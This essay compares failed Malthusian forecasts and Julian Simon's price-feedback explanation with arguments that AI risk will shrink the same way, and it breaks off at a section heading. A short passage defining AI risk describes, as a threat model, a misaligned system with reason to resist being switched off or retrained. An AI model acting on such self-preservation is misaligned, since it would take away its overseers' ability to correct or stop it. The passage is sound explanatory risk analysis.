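# Whether price signals, substitution and innovation will defeat AI risk as they defeated Malthusian forecasts

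## The failed forecasts and the feedback said to have defeated them

A Malthusian forecast predicts that population or consumption will outrun food or resources and end in collapse. It is named after the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus, who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Biologists and computer modellers revived the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, and some of them gave dates, which passed without the collapse. The best-known explanation is that scarcity raised prices, and high prices rewarded people for using less, finding substitutes and inventing. Some writers now expect the risks of artificial intelligence to shrink in the same way. Whether they are right depends on how that mechanism works and what conditions it needs.

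### What the forecasters claimed

Malthus argued that an unchecked population multiplies, and he used a doubling every 25 years as his example. Food production grows only by addition, with each 25 years adding at most the amount the land yielded at the start. After 200 years there would be 256 times as many people and nine times as much food. Something must limit the population long before then, and Malthus pointed to famine, disease, war and late marriage. He described a permanent pressure that keeps most people near subsistence and put no date on a crash, which is rather different from what later writers took from him.

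In the prologue to *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. The 1971 revision changed the period to the 1970s and 1980s. Ehrlich accepted that growing more food could save many lives, but thought that without population control it would only postpone the deaths.

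Ehrlich also sketched three scenarios in the book, which he called "just possibilities, not predictions". Two end in nuclear war, and the most cheerful one ends in perhaps half a billion deaths from starvation. Critics often attribute to him the claim that India could not feed 200 million more people by 1980, but he was quoting another expert, Raymond Ewell, with approval. The prologue, however, makes a forecast that can be checked because it includes a date and a number, and that forecast was wrong. Ehrlich wrote there that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

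*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented a computer model linking population, food production, industrial output, pollution and nonrenewable resources. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the model for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials, and ran it forward from 1900 under various assumptions. In the standard run, which assumes no major change in how the world works, industry grows until it has used up much of its resource base. Resource prices rise, mining absorbs more and more capital, and too little remains to replace worn-out machinery. Industry then collapses, and so does farming, because farms have come to depend on fertiliser and fuel.

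The team then changed the model's assumptions to see whether growth could continue. When they doubled the available resources, pollution stopped growth instead. Pollution still stopped growth when they added recycling, which cut the virgin material industry needed per unit of output to a quarter. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, arable land ran out and food became the limit.

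Meadows and colleagues wrote that the exact timing of these events was "not meaningful". They firmly claimed that growth would stop before 2100 if the system did not change, and added that people could change it. That conditional forecast has more than seventy years left to run, so it has not failed as Ehrlich's forecast of famine did. The book's table of mineral reserves, which many readers took for a list of exhaustion dates, aged badly. It showed known reserves of gold lasting nine years and petroleum twenty if consumption kept growing.

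World population was about 3.5 billion in 1970 and is now above 8 billion. Famines still killed people, in Bangladesh in 1974 and in Ethiopia in the 1980s, but far fewer than Ehrlich's prologue forecast, and the world's food supply grew faster than its population. Food per person in India rose over the following decades even as the population doubled, helped by the high-yield wheat and rice of the Green Revolution, which Ehrlich had noticed but thought too new to judge. World population growth also slowed, from around 2% a year in the late 1960s to under 1%.

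How Ehrlich interpreted the evidence in his book is more telling than the missed date. He had seen food prices rise in poor countries from about 1958 and farmers bring marginal land into use, and he listed both among the signs of an approaching food crisis, whereas an economist would see them as the first two steps out of one.

### Simon's mechanism

Julian Simon of the University of Maryland was the economist who made the most of this. He was the best-known cornucopian, someone who believes that human invention and markets can keep overcoming resource scarcity. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, Simon had thought population growth was a problem until he read a 1963 study by Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse, who found that the inflation-adjusted prices of eleven out of thirteen minerals had fallen between 1870 and 1956. He set out his own view in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981,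 expanded in 1996), whose title refers to people's capacity to invent and adapt.

Simon's *Resources and Population*, a 1996 article written for physicists, states the theory in a few sentences. If more people, or richer ones, want more copper, for example, than the mines supply at the current price, the price rises. Economists call this a price signal, a change in price from which buyers and sellers learn that a good has become scarcer or more plentiful. Unlike a newspaper warning, it also gives them a financial reason to respond. An essay from AIER, a free-market research institute, borrows a phrase from the economists Tyler Cowen and Alexander Tabarrok to describe prices as "signals wrapped up in an incentive". People can respond without knowing why copper is expensive or caring about anyone else's supply of it.

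The easy responses come first. Builders use less wire, scrap dealers pay more for old pipe, and mining companies open deposits that were not worth digging before. Substitution comes next, replacing a scarce or costly input with another that does the same job, as telephone companies did when they laid glass fibre instead of copper cable. Induced innovation, which is invention aimed at saving whatever has become expensive, is slower still. According to Simon, most of the people who look for solutions will fail, but a few successes are enough. The new supplies and substitutes then bring the price down again. This loop is a corrective feedback, a process in which a growing problem triggers responses that shrink it.

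Simon thought the discoveries prompted by a shortage leave people better off than if it had never happened, since the new techniques remain after the shortage ends. This is harder to establish than the weaker claim that scarcity leads to enough new supply to end it, because nobody can observe the history in which the shortage did not occur. But the weaker claim would be enough to rebut the famine forecasts.

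The argument also rests on a choice of measure. Simon defined scarcity by price, usually in relation to wages, and not by tonnes left in the ground. People want copper for the messages and current it carries, so the stock of copper can shrink while the thing they want gets cheaper. He took this line of thought a long way. A hydroponic farm under artificial light, he wrote, could raise a ton of food a day on a single acre, enough for a thousand people, and if land became dear one could stack such farms a hundred storeys high. (The lamps need electricity, so this exchanges a shortage of land for a large energy bill, and it works only while energy is cheap.)

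His rule for forecasting was to ask first whether there is any convincing reason to expect the coming period to differ from the past. If there is none, and the past trend has a sound explanation, the forecaster should project the trend. That first question is easy to answer for copper. For a technology with little history, the forecast depends almost entirely on the answer, and the rule doesn't help find it.

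Simon also did not think that the process works everywhere without help. A post on MasterResource, a free-market blog, quotes his view that the world's problem was a "lack of political and economic freedom" rather than too many people. If the state forbids farmers to sell at the higher price, they have little reason to plant more. Simon thought warnings mattered less. When asked whether the doomsayers might have helped bring about the improvements he described, he agreed that people who warn of real trouble help, but said he knew of no evidence that false alarms do good on balance.

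### A shortfall with a price, and one without

How far a price has to rise depends on how readily people respond to it, and economists measure that readiness as elasticity. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase what they offer. Suppose a bad harvest leaves the supply of grain 20% short of what people want at the old price. The price climbs until the buyers' cuts and the sellers' extra grain together close the gap, which gives a rule of thumb:

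percentage price rise ≈ percentage shortfall ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

If both elasticities are 0.5, the price rises by 20 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 20%. Buyers use 10% less and sellers supply 10% more. Over a few years, people get better at responding as farmers sow more land, millers waste less and households learn to cook something else. If both elasticities grow to 1, the same shortfall raises the price by 20 ÷ (1 + 1), or 10%. Buyers and sellers still contribute 10% each, but in response to half the price rise. The rule is an approximation for small changes, so these figures are rough for a 20% shortfall, but the direction is right.

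Invention affects the calculation differently because it increases the amount sellers offer at the old price. If new seed adds grain equal to 25% of the original quantity, the 20% shortfall becomes a 5% surplus. With both elasticities at 1, the price then ends up 2.5% below its starting level.

A grain market can correct itself while some of its customers starve. Ehrlich described families in Colombia who spent 80% of their income on food. If food prices rose 20%, the same meals would cost such a family 96% of its income. For these families, the fall in demand in the formula means going hungry.

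The result is different for a harm that nobody pays for. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. For example, factories might discharge waste into a river free of charge. If a dry year cuts the amount of waste the river can safely carry away by 20%, the same shortfall as in the harvest, discharging waste is still free, so there is no price to rise. Each side's response is its elasticity multiplied by the price change, which here is zero. So no factory cuts its discharge, no inventor profits from a better filter, and the full 20% shortfall falls on the people downstream, whose losses do not appear in the factories' accounts however much they care.

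A legislature can still correct the problem by capping the discharge, taxing it, or making the factories liable for the dead fish, so that polluting costs the polluter money. But somebody has to notice the harm first and then win the political argument. Smog in Los Angeles built up slowly, and people learned to live with it. Ehrlich thought it usually took deaths, like the 4,000 blamed on the London smog of 1952, to get attention.

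Simon's mechanism is a good reply to the standard run in *The Limits to Growth*, in which minerals run short, because minerals have owners and prices. It is a much weaker reply to the run with doubled resources, in which the damage comes from pollution.

### What the feedback needs

The harvest has a price, unlike the river, but the feedback loop depends on more than a price. The following list is this report's summary, not Simon's.

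1. A signal before the harm. Copper becomes dearer long before the mines are empty. Fast growth can make the notice very short, and Meadows and colleagues used a French riddle to show it: a water lily doubles in size every day and covers a pond on the thirtieth day, so on the twenty-ninth half the pond is still clear.
2. Someone who gains by acting on the signal. With grain this is the farmer who has some to sell. On the river it is nobody who is in a position to cut the waste.
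3. Something to switch to or invent. Glass fibre could replace copper because light carries messages too. A high price pays people to search, but it cannot guarantee that there is anything to find.
4. A response faster than the harm. Ewell's doubts about India were of this kind. He thought that the country could feed another 200 million people by 2000, and maybe by 1990, but not by 1980, because new techniques take time to learn.
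5. Failures that leave people able to correct them. Simon's theory assumes that most searchers fail. A dry oil well ruins its investors, and other companies go on drilling.
6. A hazard that does not counteract the response. Ore does not move away from the drill. Insects, by contrast, evolve resistance to the pesticides that farmers use on them, and farmers can find themselves spraying more each year for the same crop.

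Governments can supply the first two where markets don't, by monitoring a danger and charging for it. They have much less control over the last two, which depend mostly on the kind of hazard.

### AI risk

AI risk here means the risk of catastrophe from AI, including human extinction, and excludes lesser harms such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice. A catastrophe could result from misuse, an accident, or a loss of human control.

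Misuse is the most familiar of these. An AI system does what its users ask and helps a person or group do deliberate harm on a scale they could not otherwise reach, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid.

In an accident, nobody intends the harm and the system is not working against anyone. For example, an AI program that interprets radar data for a military command might mistake a research rocket for a missile, and officers with a few minutes to decide might believe it.

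Loss of control means AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop. The usual worry behind it is misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen even when developers are careful, because they train a modern system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Training reinforces behaviour that looks right to them, and more than one set of aims can produce that behaviour. The differences may show only later, when the system has more freedom or more ability. A capable system would then have a reason to resist correction whatever its aims were, since it would achieve few of them if it were switched off or retrained.

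The categories overlap in practice (a thief could steal a misaligned system and use it), but they differ in whether the hazard adapts to efforts to reduce it. A human attacker adapts and a misaligned system might, but an accident does not.

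## How well the market explanation fits the historical record

According to the market explanation, the predicted famines and shortages failed to arrive because prices corrected for scarcity. It therefore has to be tested both on goods that had a price and on goods that had none. The best-known evidence, a bet on five metals, is weaker than its fame suggests.

### The bet on metals

In a 1980 article in *Social Science Quarterly*, Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, as long as governments did not control their prices. His opponent could pick the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich took the bet with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On 29 September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more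 than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

In 1980, Paul Ehrlich bet Julian Simon that the real price of five metals would rise over the next ten years. The price of all five fell, although the world gained over 800 million people, more than in any earlier decade. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, the drop in the real price of a basket of the metals worth $1,000 in 1980. Tin lost about 72% of its real price. Chromium lost about 40%, nearly all of it through inflation, since its price in dollars hardly changed.

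Textbooks and newspaper columns have retold the story of the bet ever since. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) used prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 to simulate a ten-year bet starting in every possible year, with an equal dollar amount of each metal. Ehrlich would have won 60 of the 98 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 10.5%, and 49 of 83 bets lasting 25 years, with an average gain of 13.8%. The decade the two men actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

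The price of tin collapsed after an international council of governments, which had been buying tin to hold the price up, ran out of money in 1985. So part of Simon's winnings came from the failure of a price support, in a metal that arguably did not meet his own condition that the bet exclude government-controlled materials.

The 98 bets are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because they overlap. A bet from 1900 to 1910 shares nine of its ten years with the next one, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite earlier work by McClintick and Emmett, who checked each decade of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five of the ten bets by large margins, which is no better than chance. He would also have won a single bet over the whole century.

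Emmett later returned to the question with Grabowski. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski 2022) treats the bet as a short sale. A short seller sells something he does not own and promises to buy it back later, so he gains if the price falls. Simon had in effect sold Ehrlich $1,000 worth of metal. He could win at most $1,000, if the metal became worthless, while his possible loss had no limit. Ehrlich also avoided the costs of actually buying metal, which would have meant tying up the money for ten years and paying for storage. Using what each man could have known in 1980, Emmett and Grabowski found that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his metals carefully. Some of that advantage presumably comes from the terms of the bet rather than from metals growing scarcer.

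Simon lost a later bet. In 1996 he wagered $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over five years, but he paid in 1997 because he no longer expected it to fall.

### Longer price series

Ehrlich's average gain of 10.5% a decade is about 1% a year. Over the same century, American factory workers' real hourly pay rose by nearly 2% a year. In a typical decade, then, the basket became more expensive relative to other goods but took fewer hours of work to buy, so Ehrlich and Simon could each have claimed that the figures supported him.

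Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley, two writers in Simon's tradition, consistently measure prices in hours of work. *The Simon Abundance Index* (2018) found that the average price of 50 commodities fell by about 36% after inflation from 1980 to 2017. Average hourly income worldwide rose by about 80%, so the working time needed to buy the commodities fell by about 65% (0.64 ÷ 1.80 ≈ 0.35 of the starting level). Nearly half of that fall came from higher incomes rather than from the supply of commodities.

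The hours of work needed to buy a commodity are a sensible measure of how well off people are, and Simon preferred to compare prices with wages. But they are a poor test of his mechanism, because wages rise for many reasons, and a metal that is getting harder to mine can still take fewer hours to buy. Starting in 1980 also favours Simon's case, because commodity prices were unusually high that year after a decade of oil shocks and inflation.

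In *From Boom to Bust* (2019), the economist David Jacks used a much longer series, the inflation-adjusted prices of 40 commodities from 1850 to 2015, and found that on the whole they had risen modestly since 1950. Prices of commodities that are grown had mostly stagnated or fallen, while prices of those that are mined or pumped had risen. He also found long cycles in which prices stayed far above or below these trends for years. A ten-year bet covers only part of such a cycle, which largely explains why its result depends so heavily on the date.

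The correction for inflation is uncertain. In 1996 a commission appointed by the US Senate estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, because it was slow to reflect better products and cheaper shops. That error would be as large as the whole trend in the metals data. If the commission was right, real metal prices rose faster than the usual series show, which favours Ehrlich.

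None of this supports a forecast of exhaustion. The world's mines produced about half a million tonnes of copper in 1900 and more than 15 million in 2007. If the supply of copper had been nearly fixed, this thirtyfold increase would have made it prohibitively expensive, but the price fluctuated instead. That is good evidence for Simon's modest claim that supply responds strongly enough to prevent a lasting shortage, but not for his more ambitious claim that materials always end up cheaper than they started.

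### Energy prices and invention

A price can fall because people responded to scarcity, or because of a recession or the breakup of a cartel, so price series cannot settle whether the mechanism works as Simon described it. That requires evidence of the response itself, which the economist David Popp examined in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), using American patents from 1970 to 1994. He chose eleven groups of technologies that save energy or supply it in new ways, such as heat recovery and solar power, and compared their share of all patents with the price of energy.

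Patenting in these fields followed energy prices. Popp estimates a long-run elasticity of about 0.35, so a lasting 10% rise in energy prices eventually increases patenting by about 3.5%, with roughly half the effect coming within five years. By the same estimate, a lasting doubling of energy prices would increase patenting by about 27% (2^0.35 ≈ 1.27).

The analysis also had to account for what inventors already knew. A field with many recent, useful patents produced more new ones at any given price, but returns within a field diminished as researchers used up the easier ideas. High prices therefore draw money into research, but how much that research produces depends on how much good science is already available.

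Energy prices rose in the 1970s largely because oil-exporting states restricted supply, not because wells were running dry, yet inventors still responded. That fits Simon's claim that people can react to a price without knowing its cause. It also means that a price deliberately set by a government should work about as well as one caused by physical scarcity.

Popp's result establishes that expensive energy steers invention towards saving energy, but patents don't measure whether the inventions were big enough or came soon enough to end a shortage. The timing matters a great deal for food, because those forecasts were about people dying.

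### Food

*How the World Survived the Population Bomb* (Lam 2011), originally a presidential address to the Population Association of America, is the fullest account of why the predicted famines did not come. World population grew from three billion in 1960 to seven billion in 2011, but food production grew faster in every decade. Lam gave three economic reasons (market responses, innovation and globalisation) and three demographic ones (urbanisation, falling fertility and rising schooling).

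His example of a market response, rice in Vietnam, is among the cases that most directly support the market explanation. *Vietnam* (Pingali and Xuan, 1992) reports that the country imported rice for two decades even though its farmers, who worked on collective farms, had adopted modern varieties quickly and widely. From 1981 the government let individual households farm under contract, and by 1989 Vietnam was exporting rice. The political scientist Chad Raymond likewise found that output rose sharply once farmers could grow for the market. Because farmers were already planting the new varieties before the reforms, better incentives can explain at least part of the change.

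The market explanation fits the development of the seed less well, however. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government started the wheat programme in which Norman Borlaug worked. The Ford and Rockefeller Foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 1960, and its best-known variety, IR8, reached farmers in 1966. In 1971 the World Bank and a group of governments and foundations took over the financing of the international centres. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin, in *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution, 1960 to 2000* (2003), counted more than 8,000 modern varieties of eleven crops from over 400 public breeding programmes. Private companies did little breeding outside a few crops such as hybrid maize.

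Private seed companies had a good reason to stay out of wheat and rice breeding. A farmer who buys an improved variety can save part of the harvest to sow the next year or give to a neighbour, so a company that spent ten years breeding it might sell it only once. Companies did invest in hybrid maize, which loses much of its yield when resown, so farmers come back for new seed. High grain prices therefore rewarded farmers for planting the new wheat, but little of that money went to anyone for breeding it. Foundations and governments worried about hunger paid the breeders' salaries.

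Prices mattered at the next stage, when farmers adopted the new wheat. India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed wheat in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Farmers had to buy fertiliser and sink wells to get those yields, and they did so because wheat was profitable. But the Indian government also helped make it profitable by guaranteeing a minimum price and subsidising the fertiliser.

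*Two Blades of Grass* (2021), by Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender, estimates the effect of the new varieties by comparing countries that benefited earlier with countries that benefited later. The timing had little to do with countries' own policies, because breeders finished improved varieties of different crops in different years, and countries differ in which crops suit their soil and climate. They found that the varieties raised crop yields in the developing world by 44% between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay in the new varieties would have left income per person there 17% lower in 2010 and the population 223 million larger, because higher incomes reduced population growth.

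That estimate of a ten-year delay measures the benefit of starting early. Borlaug began work in Mexico 22 years before India's harvest rose sharply. A programme that started only when the Indian food crisis of the mid-1960s pushed up prices would have been too late to relieve it, however well funded.

Globalisation moved grain from countries with a surplus to countries without, and it also moved plants. The genes that made Borlaug's wheat short enough to carry a heavy head of grain came from a Japanese variety, which reached him through breeders in Washington State. Urbanisation kept many of the extra people from having to live on ever smaller farms. About a third of the world lived in towns and cities in 1960 and about half did in 2011, so well over half of the additional four billion people lived there.

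Fertility fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to about two and a half by 2011. Lam estimates that about half of the fall came from parents wanting fewer children and about half from parents becoming better able to have the number they wanted. Falling child mortality, better schooling and higher wages for women plausibly explain most of why parents wanted fewer. Contraception and family planning programmes mainly helped parents have the number they wanted.

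Smaller families also changed schooling. The average child grows up with more siblings than the average woman's number of births suggests, because large families contain more of the children. When women were having about six children each, the average schoolchild came from a family with 8.5 children. As families shrank, parents and governments could spend more on each child, and the children who stayed in school longer later had smaller families.

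These demographic changes matter as much as the plants do in determining whether there is enough food. Das Gupta (2014), in *Population, Poverty, and Climate Change*, cites a World Bank estimate that agricultural productivity has to rise by 64% between 2005 and 2055 to meet demand if things go on as usual, but would have to rise by only 25% if population stayed at its 2005 level. Simon thought of population growth as a source of inventors, and he may have been right, but fewer births account for a good part of the escape from famine.

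Lam expected food to become cheaper and offered his audience a bet on it, which the demographer Stan Becker accepted. *A Wager on Global Food Prices 2001–2020* (Becker and Lam, 2021) reports that they put $200 on each of five food groups (cereals, meat, dairy, vegetable oils and sugar) and compared average real prices in 2011–2020 with the average in 2001–2010. Food became 19% more expensive, with prices rising in all five groups, and Lam owed Becker $194.

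Lam lost the bet even though prices behaved much as his theory said they would. They rose steeply in the years before 2011, production kept growing faster than population, and prices then drifted down for most of the decade. He lost because they did not fall far enough to bring the average below that of the cheap years at the start of the century. A ten-year bet on this feedback can be lost even when prices respond much as expected, so Simon's win in 1990 is no stronger as evidence than Lam's loss. Prices look steadier over six decades. Lam puts the real price of food in 2020 close to that of 1960, with almost five billion more people to feed.

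Becker thinks this stability has depended on environmental damage that food prices do not reflect. He lists falling water tables in India, China and the United States, the loss of around ten million hectares of tropical forest a year, and the overfishing of 34% of fish stocks. Lam agreed that the market explanation is weakest here. In his 2011 address, he treated pollution and global warming separately from food and minerals because polluters face no market penalty.

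### Cod

Das Gupta describes a consensus among researchers that human invention may overcome limits on properly priced resources but is much less effective for shared ones such as oceans and the atmosphere. Fish don't fit neatly into either group, because cod are sold at a price once landed but nobody owns them while they are in the sea.

For a century, boats off Newfoundland landed perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 tonnes of northern cod a year. Then factory trawlers with freezers and sonar arrived from Europe, and the catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 before collapsing over the next decade. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, sent most foreign boats away and built up its own fleet.

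Every part of Simon's mechanism was present in some form. Cod was valuable, the industry invested, and engineers invented better ways to find and catch fish. But as cod became scarcer and more expensive, each skipper had more reason to go after what was left, because someone else would catch any fish he spared. Higher prices and better technology both sped up the depletion.

The warning signs failed as well. Government scientists judged the size of the stock partly by how much the trawlers caught per hour. Cod crowd together as their numbers fall, and trawlers could find them with sonar, so catch rates held up while the stock shrank. Inshore fishermen, who waited for the fish to come to them, saw their catches drop in the mid-1980s and complained that the official estimates were too high. When the scientists revised their figures and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, the minister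 set it at 235,000 because the lower figure would have closed fish plants.

Canada closed its northern cod fishery in July 1992, after the spawning stock had fallen to one or two per cent of its size in the early 1960s. The closure put about 30,000 people out of work. Officials announced it as a two-year pause, but the moratorium lasted until 2024, when a small commercial fishery reopened.

A government was responsible for the fishery from 1977 and set the quotas, so this was not only a market failure. Simon's followers would say that property rights were missing, and there is evidence for that. Some countries give each boat a tradable share of the total catch, so that an owner profits from a healthy stock. Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared over 11,000 fisheries in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008) and found that those with such shares were about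 half as likely to have collapsed by 2003. The shares work by giving fish in the sea a price, but somebody has to create them first and enforce a limit on the total catch.

Consumers barely noticed the collapse of Newfoundland's cod fishery. Fish farmers more than made up for the stagnant wild catch, and the world ate more fish per person in 2015 than in 1994. Substitution worked for people who wanted to eat fish, but it did not help Newfoundland or the cod.

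### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, safe gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in strong sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

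Sellers of spray cans did not have to pay for the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer, so the damage did not raise prices. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for replacements in the late 1970s and then wound the research down, because the substitutes it found would have cost more than CFCs and nobody would have bought them. In 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. The next year DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

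Governments provided the price signal for replacing CFCs. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they agreed to halve production of the main CFCs, and within five years they agreed to phase them out in rich countries by 1996. Rich countries also paid into a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. From 1990 the United States taxed CFCs at $1.37 a pound, somewhat more than the gas itself had cost. After that, events went as Simon would have predicted. Users plugged leaks and recycled, electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with soapy water or citrus extracts, and chemical companies brought new refrigerants to market. World production of CFCs fell by about 99%. The treaty's scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

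This is probably the best case for substitution and induced innovation outside an ordinary market, and it depended on a law that made the old product scarce. The law was easier to pass than most because a handful of companies made nearly all the CFCs, the substitutes turned out to be affordable, and the producers stood to profit from selling them. The harm also came slowly enough to leave thirteen years between the first warning and the treaty. Governments have been warned about carbon dioxide for far longer, but it comes from almost everything people do with energy, and Das Gupta notes that attempts to price it have had very limited success.

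Some of Simon's followers do not accept that even pollution requires a law. Joanna Szurmak and Pierre Desrochers argue that firms tend to find uses for their waste because they can make money by selling it. Nineteenth-century chemists did turn coal tar from gasworks into dyes, but this works only for waste that is worth collecting. A critic of the two, writing in Quillette's *Population and Policy*, argued that exhaust fumes would still be killing thousands of people a year in London and Los Angeles if the authorities had relied on drivers to find a use for them.

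### The bet Simon refused

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, with $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004. They predicted a warmer world with more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the air, more ozone near the ground, where it is a pollutant, and more sulphur dioxide over Asia. They also predicted less cropland, soil, firewood, ocean fish, and rice and wheat per person, less untouched tropical forest, and fewer species. The remaining trends were more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts in men, and a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

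Simon declined all 15 bets. He compared the offer to a bet on the Olympics, saying that he was ready to predict that athletes would do better at the next Games, while Ehrlich wanted to bet on the weather and the state of the track. Simon cared about human welfare itself, such as life expectancy and how much people had to eat. He also objected that government policy could push several of the trends the wrong way, and he expected countries to clean up their environment once they grew rich enough to want to.

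Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) calculated in *Care to Wager Again?* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 indicators and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Desrochers and his co-authors take Simon's side of the argument, so one can trust their 11-to-one result against him. The economist Bryan Caplan discusses these results in his essay *Truth Serum*. Extending the indicators past 2004 to the latest figures raised Simon's total to three and lowered his opponents' to nine. Part of the change came from AIDS deaths, which rose until about 2004 and then fell steeply once treatment spread.

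The result is hard to interpret because some of the 15 measures can fall while people become better off. If population grows and the area of land doesn't, land per person must fall, but farmers may still feed everyone better. Caplan points out that people also burn less firewood when they get richer and buy a stove. Most of the remaining measures concern the atmosphere, the forests and the open ocean, where nobody pays for the damage. Simon's own theory gives little reason to expect those to improve unless governments step in.

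Simon would have done well on the measures he preferred. A child born in 1994 could expect to live 66.1 years, and that figure had risen by 2.6 years by 2004 and by 6.5 years by 2018. Food supply per person also rose, as did fish consumption if farmed fish are included. Only skin cancer went slightly against him. Desrochers and his co-authors concluded from this that events had largely borne Simon out.

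So people did better while the natural systems around them were mostly getting worse. Simon's explanation is that people found other ways to get what those systems had provided. Ehrlich's is that people were living off capital, as a family can live well for years by selling the furniture. Das Gupta reports one attempt to check Ehrlich's explanation, in which the economist Kenneth Arrow and others estimated each region's total natural, human and manufactured capital per person from 1970 to 2000. It fell by 2.6% a year in sub-Saharan Africa and by 3.8% in the Middle East and North Africa. In South Asia and the United States it grew, but by less than 1% a year, far more slowly than income. These estimates are rough because they require valuing forests and soils that have no market price. But they suggest that living standards can rise for at least a few decades while total capital per person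 shrinks.

Neither side behaved especially well as a bettor. Simon had said publicly that he would bet on welfare trends, but then insisted on choosing which ones counted. *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?* quotes the Ehrlichs as writing afterwards that the offer was partly meant to show the public that Simon would not back up his claims.

### Whether the warnings helped

A forecast can fail because people believed it and acted on it. If the warnings about famine helped bring about the response, counting them simply as errors overstates the role of prices.

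Some evidence suggests that fears about population growth prompted efforts to slow it. Most Asian countries started vigorous family planning programmes in the 1960s and 1970s, and Das Gupta writes that they did so explicitly because they feared what rapid population growth would do to the poor. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* recounts that in 1966 President Lyndon Johnson sent wheat to India on condition that it speed up its own programme. *Population decline*, a review of fertility research, credits *The Population Bomb* with energising a generation of biologists who went on to study how to regulate fertility.

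A newspaper column, Creators' *Suddenly, 'The Population Bomb' Is a Population Bust*, argues that fertility fell because markets made people richer and gave women more education and better careers, and that false alarms played no part. But rising incomes cannot explain the early declines in East Asia, which came before rapid economic growth. According to figures in Quillette, the average number of children per woman fell from 6.1 in 1960 to 5.0 in 1965 in South Korea, and from 6.5 in 1965 to 2.5 in 1980 in China. Child mortality was also falling and schooling was spreading in both countries, and either could have reduced births without any warnings about overpopulation. The Chinese government also put heavy pressure on couples from the early 1970s, so China's figures don't show what people would have chosen.

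Alarm about overpopulation also did harm. During India's state of emergency, officials sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many of them by threats or force. China's one-child policy followed in 1980. People who feared overpopulation had pressed for measures of this kind, or excused them. Such harms were part of what Simon was weighing when he said he knew of no evidence that false alarms do good on balance.

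Ehrlich's own book deserves only a little of the credit. When it came out, Borlaug had been at work for about 24 years, India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and farmers were already growing IR8 rice. The warnings that mattered for food came earlier and less publicly, and they reached foundations and ministries. Ehrlich's main forecast also ruled out emergency programmes as a remedy, so if they did prevent the famine, he was wrong about them.

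Molina and Rowland gave a more useful warning. They predicted that ozone would be depleted if people kept releasing CFCs, and they described a mechanism that others could test. Governments prevented the severe loss they forecast by acting on the warning. Scientists can show this because they have measured a decline in chlorine in the upper atmosphere.

### What the record supports

The cases support a narrower claim than the one usually drawn from Simon's bet. Where people owned a good, could sell it at the going price and had time, they responded to scarcity strongly enough to prevent a lasting shortage. The copper mines, Vietnam's rice farmers and Popp's patents are good evidence of this. For food, price was one cause among several. It induced farmers to plant, but much of the seed and a good part of the fall in births came from people no market was paying to respond.

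Outcomes have varied among unpriced goods. Governments made CFCs expensive while the damage to the ozone layer was still reversible, and companies then developed substitutes. Canada had authority over its cod for fifteen years before the collapse, with scientists and a quota system in place, but used them too late. The outcome depended on whether anyone got a reliable warning and acted on it against the interests of the people doing the damage.

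The historical record does not justify a success rate for the market explanation. There are only a few independent cases, and writers on both sides chose them because they were striking. The cases also all concern dangers that grew over years or decades.

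## The case that AI risk will be handled the same way

Optimists about AI need a mechanism that would reduce its risks the way rising prices eased copper shortages, and they have suggested four. Customers want AI systems that follow instructions, so a developer has to make its product safe to sell it. Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers. Early failures will be small, and people will fix them before worse ones happen. Societies spend more on safety as they grow richer.

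These arguments can fail separately. For instance, an AI system that follows its customers' instructions perfectly will also follow a terrorist's, and much then depends on the defenders. But few of the writers who compare AI with the failed famine forecasts distinguish between the arguments, and several rely mostly on the comparison.

### The comparison with Ehrlich

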